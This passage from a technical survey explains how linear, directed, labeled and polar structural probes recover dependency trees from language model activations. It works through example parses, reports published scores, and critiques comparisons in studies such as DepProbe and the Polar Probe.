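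Flat probes can also find branching structure in reasoning models. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, asked models to find paths through small binary trees with randomly numbered nodes. They reduced the activations to ten dimensions, then fitted a linear projection to between two and five dimensions and used Euclidean distance in that space to predict tree distance. The probes predicted tree distance well in the middle-to-late layers of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, even though Euclidean distance can't represent a branching tree exactly. Probes trained on trees with one or two levels below the root also transferred to trees with three or four, although predictions of depth transferred much less well than those of distance.

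Dawes and colleagues then removed the subspace that the probes had found, and the model's accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six directions along which its reasoning activations varied most. Chen and colleagues did no such intervention for syntax, so the evidence that a model uses the detected structure is stronger for the flat probes. *H-Probes* uses only linear probes, so it doesn't show whether hyperbolic ones would have predicted the distances better.

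Other evidence comes from the vectors that a model assigns to tokens, its units of text, before it processes any context. *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these vectors have hyperbolic characteristics, with frequent tokens such as "the" close to the origin and rarer ones such as "dog" further out. A dependency probe is meant to measure a different hierarchy. In "The dog chased a cat", the two determiners are the most frequent words but also the deepest in the tree, so a depth probe must place them furthest from the origin. A model's vocabulary could therefore have a hyperbolic layout even if its representation of syntax does not.

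## Recovering directed and labeled arcs

The kernel and hyperbolic probes measure distance in new ways, but their trees are still undirected and unlabeled. DirProbe and DepProbe also predict distance, and they add a second matrix. In DirProbe, this matrix predicts each word's depth, which gives every arc a direction. In DepProbe, it predicts each word's grammatical relation, which labels the arcs. The word most likely to have the label "root" then determines their directions. The learned parts of both probes are linear.

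### Why distance alone cannot give direction

The distance between "dog" and "chased" is the same in both directions, so it can't show which word is the head. Switching to a kernel or hyperbolic distance doesn't help, because distances are symmetric by definition.

An undirected tree needs only a root to become directed, because every arc must point away from the root. In "The dog chased a cat", choosing "chased" as the root fixes the direction of all four arcs. DepProbe uses only the root to direct the arcs, while DirProbe compares the depths of all the words.

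### DirProbe: direction from depth

The method now known as DirProbe comes from a comparison of two annotation schemes by Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* They train Hewitt and Manning's distance and depth probes separately, then use both to score every possible arc from a head i to a dependent j:

score(i → j) = −(predicted distance between i and j) if i is shallower than j

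score(i → j) = −∞ otherwise

A score of minus infinity rules out an arc. Kulmizev and colleagues also add an artificial node with a single arc to the shallowest word, which makes that word the root. The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm then finds the directed tree with the highest total score. It first gives each word its best-scoring head. If some of these arcs form a cycle, it merges the cycle into a single node and repeats the procedure.

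Cycles cannot form in DirProbe because every permitted arc leads from a shallower word to a deeper one. Decoding therefore reduces to assigning each word except the root the nearest shallower word as its head. The paper doesn't mention this simplification, but it follows from the scores.

Depth can also correct an error in the distances. In the faulty prediction from the first section, the minimum spanning tree joined "a" to both "chased" and "cat", because "a" was closer to each of them than they were to each other. With correct depths, DirProbe doesn't allow "cat" to depend on the deeper word "a", so "cat" attaches to "chased" despite the longer distance. "A" then attaches to "cat", its nearest shallower word, and the tree is correct.

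The depth probe can also introduce errors. Suppose the distances are perfect but the depth probe assigns "The" a depth of 0.9 and "dog" a depth of 1.1. "The" can no longer depend on "dog", so it attaches to "chased", and the tree loses an edge that the distance probe had predicted correctly.

Kulmizev and colleagues tested the method on 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language. The UAS reached about 79 percent in the best cases with BERT, while the highest score with ELMo was 65 percent, for Hindi. BERT's best single layers were 7 and 8, but a learned weighted average of all layers usually did better. Cutting every treebank to 3,664 sentences, the size of the smallest, made little difference overall.

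They anticipate the objection that a probe with two sources of supervision may be too expressive. They respond that they train the two parts separately, on different properties of the tree, and never optimize for UAS. This defense is reasonable, although the combined probe still has twice as many parameters as the distance probe alone.

### DepProbe, line by line

DepProbe adds labels. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, start from the fact that every word in a dependency tree has exactly one incoming arc, if "root" counts as the label of an arc into the root. They can therefore treat a relation as a property of the dependent and predict it from that word's vector alone. A matrix L turns the vector into one score for each relation, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

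p(relation k | word i) = exp((Lhᵢ)ₖ) / Σ over all relations m of exp((Lhᵢ)ₘ)

Training minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −ln p(correct relation) over the words of a sentence. If "dog" is a subject and L gives that relation a probability of 0.70, the word adds 0.36 to the sum; at 0.99 it would add 0.01. Softmax is nonlinear, but it preserves the order of the scores, so choosing a label only requires comparing linear functions of the vector.

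The matrix B predicts distances as in the original probe, except that the published formulas fit the plain Euclidean distance to the number of arcs, whereas Hewitt and Manning fitted the squared distance. Coenen and colleagues showed that plain distance can represent only chains exactly, so B can't fit most trees exactly. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues neither explain the choice nor compare the two versions. The choice doesn't affect decoding with a given B, because squaring preserves the order of distances, but it may affect which B is learned.

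To parse a sentence, DepProbe follows these steps:

1. Compute the distances between all words from B, and the relation probabilities of every word from L.
2. Take the word with the highest probability of "root" as the root.
3. Start the tree with that word alone.
4. Find the shortest distance between a word in the tree and a word outside it.
5. Draw an arc from the word in the tree to the word outside, which becomes the dependent.
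6. Label the arc with the dependent's most probable relation other than "root".
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the tree contains every word.

Apart from the labels, this is Prim's algorithm started from the predicted root. The minimum spanning tree is the same from any starting point unless some distances are tied, so DepProbe finds the same undirected edges as a distance probe with the same B. The root only determines the direction of each edge.

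On multilingual BERT, B has 768 × 128 entries and L has 768 × 37, with one column for each relation in Universal Dependencies. Together they have about 127,000 parameters, compared with 197,000 for a DirProbe with two matrices of rank 128.

### Parsing the example sentence

Suppose L produces these probabilities for "The dog chased a cat", leaving out relations with negligible probabilities:

| Word | root | subject | object | determiner |
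|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | .00 | .01 | .00 | .99 |
| dog | .05 | .70 | .24 | .01 |
| chased | .93 | .02 | .04 | .01 |
| a | .00 | .00 | .01 | .99 |
| cat | .03 | .27 | .69 | .01 |

"Chased" has the highest probability of "root", so the tree starts there. Suppose also that B puts "chased" and "dog" at 0.9, "The" and "dog" at 1.0, "chased" and "cat" at 1.1, and "a" and "cat" at 0.8, with all other pairs further apart. DepProbe then adds the remaining words one at a time:

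| Words in the tree | Shortest distance to a word outside | Arc added | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| chased | chased–dog, 0.9 | chased → dog | subject |
| chased, dog | dog–The, 1.0 | dog → The | determiner |
| chased, dog, The | chased–cat, 1.1 | chased → cat | object |
| chased, dog, The, cat | cat–a, 0.8 | cat → a | determiner |

Although "a" and "cat" are the closest pair of words in the sentence, their edge comes last because neither word is in the tree until "cat" joins it. The resulting tree is correct, with a UAS and LAS of 100 percent. For "A cat chased the dog", the undirected edges would be the same, but L would have to label "cat" as the subject and "dog" as the object. It can do this only if BERT's vectors for the two nouns reflect their roles in the sentence.

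### The cost of a wrong root

Now suppose that L gives "dog" the highest probability of being the root. The undirected edges stay the same, and only the arc between "dog" and "chased" changes direction:

| Word | Correct head | Head with "dog" as root | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | dog | yes |
| dog | chased | none (root) | no |
| chased | none (root) | dog | no |
| a | cat | cat | yes |
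| cat | chased | chased | yes |

One reversed arc gives two words the wrong head, because the true root gains a head and the false root loses its own. UUAS stays at 100 percent, while UAS drops to 60 percent. LAS also drops to 60 percent, since the same two words have the wrong labels. "Dog" is now labeled "root", and "chased" gets its most probable remaining label, "object", with a probability of only .04.

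If the false root is k arcs away from the true one, the k arcs between them reverse and k + 1 words get the wrong head. All other words keep their heads, because their route to the path between the two roots doesn't change. Choosing "The" as the root of the example would reverse two arcs and give three of the five words the wrong head. In a correctly connected twenty-word sentence, a false root next to the true one lowers UAS by 10 points, and one four arcs away lowers it by 25. Only the two roots get the wrong labels, however far apart they are. The words between them keep their correct labels, but LAS still counts them as errors because their heads are wrong.

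DirProbe makes only two or three errors when it picks a false root, however far that word is from the true root, if the distances are accurate and only the false root's depth is out of order. The words between the two roots can still be attached to their correct heads. The true root and the false root get the wrong heads, and one more word may too if it is equally close to its real head and to the false root.

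DepProbe can also point a correct edge the wrong way even when the root is right. With the faulty distances between "chased", "a" and "cat", it starts at "chased", attaches "a" to it and then attaches "cat" to "a", although "a" should depend on "cat". UUAS is still 75 percent, but UAS is only 60 percent because "a" and "cat" both have the wrong head. DirProbe parsed the same sentence correctly.

In *Seeing Syntax*, Dumpala, Arps and colleagues (2024) trained DepProbe on the English Web Treebank, and their results show the combined effect of these errors. On layer 6 of RoBERTa-base, a model closely related to BERT, DepProbe had a UUAS of 75.3 percent and a UAS of 71.3 percent. It chose the wrong root in 11.5 percent of sentences.

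### Scores on 13 treebanks

The main DepProbe experiment covers 13 languages, from Arabic and Basque to Japanese and Turkish. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared DepProbe with their own version of DirProbe and with a biaffine parser, which also retrained multilingual BERT and adjusted 183 million parameters in all. They trained each system on one language, then tested it on that language and on the other twelve:

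| System | UAS, same language | LAS, same language | UAS, other languages | LAS, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biaffine parser | 91 | 88 | 52 | 35 |
| DirProbe | about 70 | – | about 36 | – |
| DepProbe | 67 | 60 | 38 | 22 |

These are averages, and DepProbe's LAS reached 73 percent in its best language. The scores include punctuation, which most studies of probes leave out, so they aren't directly comparable with theirs.

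DepProbe's LAS of 60 is evidence that much of the full, labeled tree is linearly readable. Of the words that DepProbe attaches correctly, about 90 percent also get the right label, against 97 percent for the parser. Attachment errors therefore account for most of the gap between the two systems. Some of the gap comes from retraining BERT, so it doesn't measure how much syntax is missing from the original vectors.

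DirProbe's lead of three UAS points more likely comes from the additional information in the depth matrix than from its decoder. The depth matrix lets DirProbe override a misleading distance and makes a wrong root less damaging. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute the lead to the decoder's greater complexity, but the decoder just chooses the nearest shallower word, which is no more complex than Prim's algorithm.

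In other languages, DepProbe is about two points ahead. The order of word depths may transfer less well between languages than the identity of the root. This would hurt DirProbe, which depends on the whole order.

### Which relations and arcs fail

DepProbe recovered structure best from layer 6 of BERT, with a UUAS of 78 on English development sentences, and labels best from layer 7, with 86 percent accuracy. All the results for the 13 languages use these two layers.

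DepProbe labels words about as accurately as the full parser for many relations, including punctuation, determiners, auxiliaries, case markers and conjunctions. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues point out that such words mostly come from closed classes, which are small fixed sets of words with similar vectors, such as "the" and "a". DepProbe also does fairly well on adjectives, adverbs and subjects, and somewhat less well on objects.

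Labeling is harder when many different words can have the same relation. In English the copula, which links a subject to a description, is nearly always a form of "be", and DepProbe labels it correctly 85 percent of the time. Japanese has a larger set of copulas that overlaps with other relations, and DepProbe labels them correctly 65 percent of the time. DepProbe also does much worse than the parser on clauses that act as subjects or objects, and on rare relations such as the link between a slip of the tongue and its correction.

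DepProbe's most damaging weakness is in labeling the root, where its accuracy is 14 points below the parser's. Both systems tend to give the root a different label that suits its part of speech, so a root noun may be labeled as a subject. About 70 percent of roots are verbs, and DepProbe mistakes these for the verb of a subordinate or loosely attached clause twice as often as the parser does. Since DepProbe's arrows all depend on the root, misidentifying it also produces wrong heads.

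Across all 13 languages, DepProbe finds the correct head for 69.7 percent of words and the parser for 92.1 percent. Both become less accurate on very long arcs, though the parser's accuracy drops less. But only 6.7 percent of arcs span more than ten words, and the median arc spans two, so long arcs can't account for most of DepProbe's errors. Many of the wrong heads it chooses are within five words of the correct one.

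### Predicting how well a parser transfers

Many languages have little or no parsed text, so developers train a parser on another language and hope that it transfers. DepProbe can help them choose that language. It trains in about 15 minutes, whereas a full parser takes about two hours for each candidate language.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested whether DepProbe can predict the biaffine parser's performance on all 169 combinations of a training language and a test language. DepProbe's LAS had a correlation of .97 with the parser's LAS, compared with .86 for a baseline that measures how similar two languages are in grammar and sounds. Labels helped, but even without them DepProbe was a better predictor than DirProbe, with a correlation of .94 between its UAS and the parser's, compared with .91 for DirProbe.

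They also report that DepProbe picks the best source language 94 percent of the time. This figure comes from Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they order differently. They used a version that gives more weight to pairs near the top of the ranking and got .88, so the share in agreement is (.88 + 1) / 2, or 94 percent.

The 94 percent is therefore the chance of choosing the better of two source languages, not the best of all of them. Each target language has 12 possible sources, which form 66 pairs, so a ranking could order 62 pairs (94 percent) correctly and still put the wrong language first. The 169 combinations also appear to include the 13 in which the training and test languages are the same. Both systems score high on these, which raises the correlation, although no prediction is needed for them.

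Müller-Eberstein and colleagues then examined which part of the probe best predicts transfer. For each pair of languages, they measured the angles between the spaces that the trained matrices pick out. Similarity between the label matrices correlated at .73 with the parser's LAS, compared with .68 for the distance matrices and .62 for the depth matrices. This fits DirProbe's weaker results in other languages, since DirProbe uses the depth matrix in place of DepProbe's label matrix.

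### Ranking language models

In a follow-up, *Sort by Structure*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) keep the language fixed and vary the model to test whether DepProbe can predict which language model will make the best parser after full training. They tested four to six models for each of nine languages, 46 combinations in all. When they compared two models, the one with the higher DepProbe LAS made the better parser 79 percent of the time.

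In this experiment, the labels added almost nothing. The weighted Kendall's τ was .58 for LAS and .57 for UUAS, which needs only the original distance probe. A developer who wants to rank models could therefore leave out the label matrix with little loss.

Most of the wrong predictions involved RemBERT, a multilingual model from 2021. DepProbe consistently ranked it low, yet it made the best parser in four of the nine languages. Without it, the success rate rises to 89 percent. To find out why, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also trained the biaffine parser on the frozen vectors of three multilingual models. Averaging their LAS figures over the nine languages gives:

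| Model | DepProbe | Parser on frozen vectors | Parser with full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 54.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |
| XLM-R | 54.8 | 57.4 | 88.3 |
| RemBERT | 22.1 | 49.9 | 89.2 |

With frozen vectors, RemBERT still scores lower on average than the other two models. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that RemBERT contains less syntactic information before training, and that DepProbe's linear form isn't the limiting factor.

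The first conclusion is plausible, but the table is hard to reconcile with the second. Replacing DepProbe with the nonlinear parser adds 9 points for multilingual BERT and 3 for XLM-R, but 28 for RemBERT. In Ancient Greek, RemBERT rises from last place, with a LAS of 15.3, to first, with 54. Its vectors evidently contain a good deal of syntactic information that DepProbe does not recover.

Letting DepProbe combine all of RemBERT's layers changed its LAS by no more than a point, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the low score. RemBERT may encode the missing syntax nonlinearly, or DepProbe may have trained badly on RemBERT's vectors, for instance because of their scale. The published results don't show which explanation is right. In either case, a low DepProbe score is weak evidence that a model lacks syntax, and DepProbe's success on multilingual BERT may not extend to other models.

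### Labels without heads

DepProbe labels each word rather than each pair of words. Since every word has only one head, this is enough to produce a labeled tree. But L never receives the head's vector, so a label doesn't depend on where the decoder attaches the word. If DepProbe attached "dog" to "cat" by mistake, the arc would still be labeled "subject". DepProbe also chooses each label separately, so it can give "chased" two subjects.

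Other probes do use both words. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) takes each word's head from the treebank, joins the vectors of the two words, and predicts the relation from the result. The Polar Probe, from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), predicts the relation from the difference between the two vectors.

Because L uses only one word at a time, many of its labels may come from the identity of the word. Dumpala and colleagues' results give an idea of how many. They include layer 0, where the vectors don't yet contain any information about the other words in the sentence, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions:

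| Text model and layer | Labels correct (%) | Root found (%) | UUAS (%) | LAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, layer 0 | 66.1 | 64.1 | 55.1 | 34.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, layer 6 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 75.3 | 64.4 |
| CLIP, layer 0 | 64.9 | 60.8 | 53.9 | 33.0 |
| CLIP, layer 6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 38.9 | 26.3 |

DepProbe gets two thirds of the labels right on RoBERTa's layer 0, so most of its 86 percent accuracy at layer 6 doesn't require context. For example, a determiner is easy to recognize by itself. The other 20 points are better evidence of syntax because they depend on information that RoBERTa adds to a word's vector from the rest of the sentence. Overall label accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the layer-0 score.

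Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, tried to separate syntax from meaning by testing DepProbe on grammatical nonsense. In sentences from five languages, they replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with others that fit the same grammatical slots. DepProbe's scores fell but stayed well above half their original level, and attachment scores fell more than labeling scores. They take this as a sign that DepProbe learns syntax independently of meaning.

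This is fair evidence for attachment, because the new sentences break up familiar combinations such as "dog" and "chased". It is weaker evidence for labels, because each replacement word already appeared in the treebank with the same relation to its head, so a noun that replaced a subject had been a subject elsewhere. Determiners and other function words stayed in place, apart from small adjustments such as changing "an" to "a" before a consonant. A probe that had only memorized which words tend to be subjects would therefore still do fairly well.

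The label matrix is also separate from the geometry of the tree. B and L share no parameters, and in the main experiment they use different layers. Training adds their losses, but neither loss affects the other matrix. In CLIP, label accuracy rises by 7 points from layer 0 to layer 6, while UUAS falls by 15.

DepProbe's results therefore support the view that distances in the tree and the relations of individual words can each be read linearly. They don't show that the subject arc from "chased" to "dog" has its own direction in the space where B measures distances.

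## The Polar Probe: relation type and direction in the angle between words

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues proposed the Polar Probe in 2024, in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. It uses one matrix for the whole tree, whereas DepProbe needs two. After the matrix transforms the word vectors, the distance between two words shows whether an edge joins them, and the direction of the difference between their vectors shows the edge's relation type and which word is the head. The Polar Probe recovers about as many edges as the linear probe and also labels and directs most of them. Its reported score is nearly double the linear probe's, but the comparison favors the Polar Probe because the linear probe was trained without labels.

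### Clusters without label training

The idea has a precursor. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained the ordinary linear probe on 11 languages and then examined the transformed vectors themselves. For every arc they computed

v = B(h_head − h_dependent)

For the arc from "chased" to "dog", the difference vector v is the transformed vector of "chased" minus that of "dog". Training pushes the squared length of v towards 1 but does not constrain its direction. If arcs with the same label have similar difference vectors, the similarity can't come from training on labels.

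Chi and colleagues used a probe of rank 32 and plotted the difference vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighboring points close together. The arcs formed clusters that largely matched Universal Dependencies labels, with subjects separate from objects. English and French arcs with the same label fell into the same cluster, even in a space learned from English trees alone. Spanish arcs also formed clear clusters in a space learned from the other ten languages.

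The clusters only partly matched the official labels. Determiners split into several groups, including definite articles, indefinite articles and possessives, and definite articles at the start of a sentence formed their own cluster. Phrases such as "in the park" mostly clustered with subjects if they came early in the sentence and with objects if they came later. Some clusters therefore reflect particular words or word order more than grammatical relations.

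Two comparisons help show where the clusters come from. When Chi and colleagues replaced multilingual BERT's attention layers with random ones, the clusters became much less coherent and mostly grouped arcs that shared a word, such as "for" or the French "pour". They also replaced the probe with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Many clusters remained, but subjects and objects overlapped. Training the probe on distances evidently brings out the difference between subject and object, although the training data don't contain it.

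The clusters do not show that each relation has its own direction, because t-SNE preserves neighborhoods rather than angles. Vectors for one relation can form several patches that lie in different directions from the origin. Chi and colleagues saw no significant trends when they plotted the same vectors with PCA. They presented the clusters as a qualitative finding and did not measure how well the clusters matched the labels.

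### One matrix and two losses

The Polar Probe tests the stronger claim that each relation type has one direction. It keeps the linear probe's squared distance and absolute-error loss, and adds an angular loss computed only on pairs of words joined by an arc.

Write s for the difference vector of an arc, head minus dependent, before B transforms it. The angular loss compares two arcs, s and s′, by the cosine of the angle between their transformed vectors:

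cos(Bs, Bs′) = (Bs · Bs′) / (‖Bs‖ ‖Bs′‖)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The loss is then

angular loss = average over pairs of arcs of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the two arcs have the same relation and 0 if they don't. "The dog chased a cat" has four arcs and therefore six pairs of arcs. The two determiner arcs should have a cosine of 1, and the other five pairs should be perpendicular. If the determiner arcs have a cosine of 0.6, that pair contributes 0.16.

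Training minimizes the distance loss plus λ times the angular loss, and Diego-Simón and colleagues set λ to 10. For a single arc, the distance loss determines the length, while the angular loss affects only the direction because the cosine doesn't depend on length.

Common relations dominate the angular loss. If a relation accounts for 1 percent of all arcs, only one pair in 10,000 consists of two arcs with that relation, so failing to align them adds little to the loss. The 2024 study also scores the labels with balanced accuracy, which gives rare relations the same weight as common ones.

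After training, the probe computes a reference direction, or prototype, for each relation by averaging the transformed difference vectors of that relation's arcs in a pool of 10,000 training arcs. This step adds no trained parameters.

### Decoding the example

To parse a sentence, the Polar Probe follows these steps:

1. Compute all pairwise distances and find the minimum spanning tree.
2. For each edge, subtract the second word's transformed vector from the first word's.
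3. Compute the cosine between this difference and every prototype.
4. Take the relation with the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, as the label.
5. If that cosine is positive, make the first word the head. If it is negative, make the second word the head.

The last step works because subtracting in the opposite order reverses the vector. "Chased" minus "dog" lies on the same line as "dog" minus "chased" but points the other way, so the probe can read the relation from the line and the head from the direction along it.

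Suppose the prototypes for subject, object and determiner are the three axes of a three-dimensional space. With "chased" at the origin, each dependent lies one step backwards from its head along the axis of its relation:

| Word | Position on the subject, object and determiner axes |
|---|---|
| chased | (0, 0, 0) |
| dog | (−1, 0, 0) |
| The | (−1, 0, −1) |
| cat | (0, −1, 0) |
| a | (0, −1, −1) |

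The four true edges have a squared length of 1 and all other pairs are further apart, so the spanning tree is correct. The decoder then labels and directs its edges:

| Edge | First word minus second | Closest prototype | Cosine | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The, dog | (0, 0, −1) | determiner | −1 | dog |
| dog, chased | (−1, 0, 0) | subject | −1 | chased |
| chased, cat | (0, 1, 0) | object | 1 | chased |
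| a, cat | (0, 0, −1) | determiner | −1 | cat |

In "A cat chased the dog", the nouns would swap positions. "Cat" would lie at (−1, 0, 0) and "dog" at (0, −1, 0), so the decoder would label "cat" as the subject.

Real difference vectors don't line up so exactly with a prototype. If "dog" minus "chased" were (−0.8, 0.3, 0.1), its cosines with the three prototypes would be −0.93, 0.35 and 0.12. The probe would still label the relation "subject" and identify "chased" as the head.

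The Polar Probe doesn't have to find the root separately, because the root is the word that no edge points to. A wrong sign affects only one edge, unlike a wrong root in DepProbe. But because the decoder directs each edge independently, the result may not be a proper tree. For example, if it reversed only the edge between "dog" and "The", "dog" would have two heads.

Most of the Polar Probe is linear. B is the same kind of matrix as in Hewitt and Manning's probe, and the difference vector is a subtraction. The cosine divides by the length of the difference vector, but that length is the same for every relation, so it doesn't affect which relation is chosen. The label therefore comes from comparing the absolute values of linear functions of the difference vector. The Polar Probe adds a training objective for angles and one reference direction per relation.

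### Where distance and direction conflict

The positions in the example give the wrong distance between "The" and "a". "The" minus "a" is (−1, 1, 0), whose squared length is 2, but the words are four arcs apart in the tree. The path between them crosses a determiner arc at each end. Both arcs have the same direction in the space, and the path crosses them in opposite directions, so the two steps cancel. In the exact layout by Coenen and colleagues, every arc in a sentence has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The angular loss instead gives the same direction to all arcs with the same relation, so the two losses can't both reach zero on this sentence.

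Here the conflict doesn't affect the spanning tree, which is still correct. It matters more when one head has two dependents with the same relation. In "The big old dog chased a cat", both adjectives modify "dog". If their arcs have length 1 and point in the same direction, "big" and "old" are at the same point. The decoder would then join them and lose one of the correct edges.

For two arcs of length 1 from the same head, the squared distance between the dependents is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the arcs. The decoder attaches both adjectives to "dog" only if this distance is greater than 1, so the cosine must be below 0.5 (an angle of more than 60 degrees), but the angular loss pushes the cosine toward 1.

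A compromise is possible if each arc combines a component that all arcs of its relation share with a private component perpendicular to everything else. The outcome depends on how much of an arc's squared length is shared:

| Shared part | "big" to "old" (2 in the tree) | "The" to "a" (4 in the tree) | Cosine between an arc and its prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.63 |
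| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The first row is the layout by Coenen and colleagues, which has no labels, and the last is the pure polar code. In the middle row, the edges decode correctly and the labels are easy to read, because the private components cancel in the average and the other prototypes are still perpendicular to the arc. A trained Polar Probe presumably falls somewhere in this range. On Llama-2, its UUAS matches that of the linear probe, so the angular loss causes few additional edge errors overall. The average UUAS could still hide errors among repeated modifiers, which a breakdown by repeated relations would show.

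### Scores on three models

The 2024 experiments used the English Web Treebank, which had 11,827 training sentences after those with email or web addresses were removed. The models were BERT-large and two seven-billion-parameter generative models from 2023, Llama-2 and Mistral. All three gave their best labeled trees at layer 16, with a LAS of 70.2 for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2 and 60.6 for Mistral.

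The paper's abstract describes the code as increasingly precise in the latest frontier models, but BERT-large, the oldest and smallest of these three models, scores highest. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probe works best with models that learn by filling in blanks. BERT-large is the only one of the three that learns this way, but it also differs from the other two in age, size and training text.

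On Llama-2, the LAS was highest at a rank of 128, the upper end of the range in which Hewitt and Manning's scores leveled off. The labels therefore seem to need few extra dimensions. Perpendicular prototypes for all 37 relations take up 37 of the 128 dimensions, leaving 91 for private components.

To measure the angles directly, Diego-Simón and colleagues used the AUC, or area under the curve. In this case, it is the probability that two arcs with the same relation have a higher cosine than two arcs with different relations, so guessing gives 50 percent:

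| Space in which the angles are measured | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95 |
| Model's own vectors, no probe | 80 |
| Linear probe | 74 |
| Polar Probe on a randomly initialized model | 50 |

The 80 percent for the model's own vectors is surprisingly high. Diego-Simón and colleagues think that words with the same part of speech lie close together, so subtracting a noun's vector from a verb's gives a similar result in almost any sentence. If so, much of the Polar Probe's success may also depend on parts of speech.

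In Chi and colleagues' t-SNE plots, a probe trained on distances separated subjects from objects. Here the linear probe, also trained on distances, reaches only 74 percent, and the angles are less informative than they are without a probe. These results can both hold if each relation occupies a few separate regions and has no single direction.

The random model is a weak control. Even random vectors would let a probe recognize a frequent word such as "the", so an AUC at chance suggests that the probe learned almost nothing from these inputs. Trained word vectors, taken before any context is added, would be a more informative control, since DepProbe got two thirds of its labels right from such vectors.

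### What the near-doubling compares

According to the abstract, the Polar Probe outperforms the linear probe "by nearly two folds". On Llama-2, its label accuracy is about 80 percent higher in relative terms and its LAS about 90 percent higher. UUAS is the same, so the gain comes entirely from labeling and directing the edges.

The linear probe doesn't produce labels, so the comparison computes a prototype for each relation by averaging its difference vectors in the probe's space. If the ratio of 1.9 holds at layer 16, the linear probe has a LAS of about 33. The near-doubling comes from training on labels, so it is weak evidence about whether a polar code is a better way to represent them. The linear probe's score may be more interesting, because it means that a probe trained only on distances already has difference vectors that label and direct about a third of all arcs.

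DepProbe, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained on labels, is a fairer comparison. Diego-Simón and colleagues write that the Polar Probe matches it, but they did not include it among their baselines. Dumpala and colleagues report the closest available figure, a LAS of 64.4 for DepProbe on the same treebank with RoBERTa-base. That lies between the Polar Probe's scores for Llama-2 and BERT-large, so the claimed match is plausible.

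The comparison is only rough, however, because RoBERTa-base has half as many layers as BERT-large, and the two studies may have filtered the sentences differently. DepProbe's LAS also includes the root word, whereas the Polar Probe's covers only the arcs between words.

A proper test would train DepProbe and the Polar Probe on the same layer with the same rank. On BERT-large at rank 128, DepProbe would have about 169,000 parameters and the Polar Probe about 131,000, since it doesn't need a label matrix. Equal scores would show that one space can hold both distances and labels without a loss of accuracy. If DepProbe scored clearly higher, that would show that some of the label information lies outside that space or isn't encoded as a direction.

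Researchers knew before 2024 that labels are linearly readable. Chi and colleagues noted in 2020 that classifiers trained on labels were very accurate on multilingual BERT, but that such accuracy doesn't show how a model organizes the labels. The Polar Probe is more informative on this point because it succeeds only if the labels take a particular geometric form.

### How much the head contributes

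The difference vector involves both words, so it might seem to capture the relation between them where DepProbe captures only a property of the dependent. The algebra suggests a smaller difference. Write V for the prototype of a relation, scaled to length 1, and w for BᵀV. Once an arc points the right way, the relation's score is proportional to

V · B(h_head − h_dependent) = w · h_head − w · h_dependent

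This is one number for the head minus one number for the dependent, with no term that depends on both. "Dog" and "cat" have the same head, so "chased" contributes equally to the two nouns' subject scores, and equally to their object scores. The difference that leads the probe to label one noun as the subject and the other as the object must therefore be in the nouns' own vectors.

A language model could produce such angles by giving every noun a mark that encodes its role but not which verb the role belongs to. The link to the verb would then have to come from the distance between the two words. The Polar Probe's success is compatible with this simpler arrangement, which resembles the word-level labels that DepProbe reads.

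The head still has some influence. Suppose, for example, that a false edge joins "dog" and "cat". In the idealized Polar Probe, "dog" minus "cat" is (−1, 1, 0), which has a cosine of −0.71 with the subject prototype and 0.71 with the object prototype. No relation fits well, so the angle is evidence that the edge is false. The decoder doesn't use this evidence, because it chooses all the edges by distance before it computes any angles.

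### Nested sentences

If a relation has its own direction, that direction should be the same in simple and complicated sentences. To test this, Diego-Simón and colleagues wrote 100 sentences with a common structure, along with two shorter versions of each:

- The book fascinates my teacher.
- The book that the boy reads fascinates my teacher.
- The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher.

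"Book" is the subject of "fascinates" in all three sentences. The two words are adjacent in the first and eight positions apart in the last, but they are always one arc apart in the tree.

The words of the main clause kept nearly the same positions at every level of nesting when projected onto two dimensions with PCA. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the probe identified relations reliably inside and outside the main clause. They take this as support for a consistent coordinate system, in which the subject arc points the same way no matter how much text separates the two words it connects.

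The drawings are consistent with that interpretation, but the sentences all follow one pattern. A model that marked "book" as a subject and "fascinates" as a main verb would also keep these words in the same positions, for the reason given above. A projection onto two dimensions also hides differences in the other dimensions. A 2025 study by Diego-Simón and colleagues examines more systematically where the probe fails.

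Nesting also makes the conflict between the two losses worse. "Boy" is the subject of "reads", which modifies "book", which is the subject of "fascinates". In a pure polar code, the two subject steps lie on the same line and add up to length 2. The squared distance from "boy" to "fascinates" is then 4 + 1 = 5, while the tree distance is 3. The spanning tree can still be correct, but the distances between words at different levels no longer match their tree distances.

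### From grammar to described scenes

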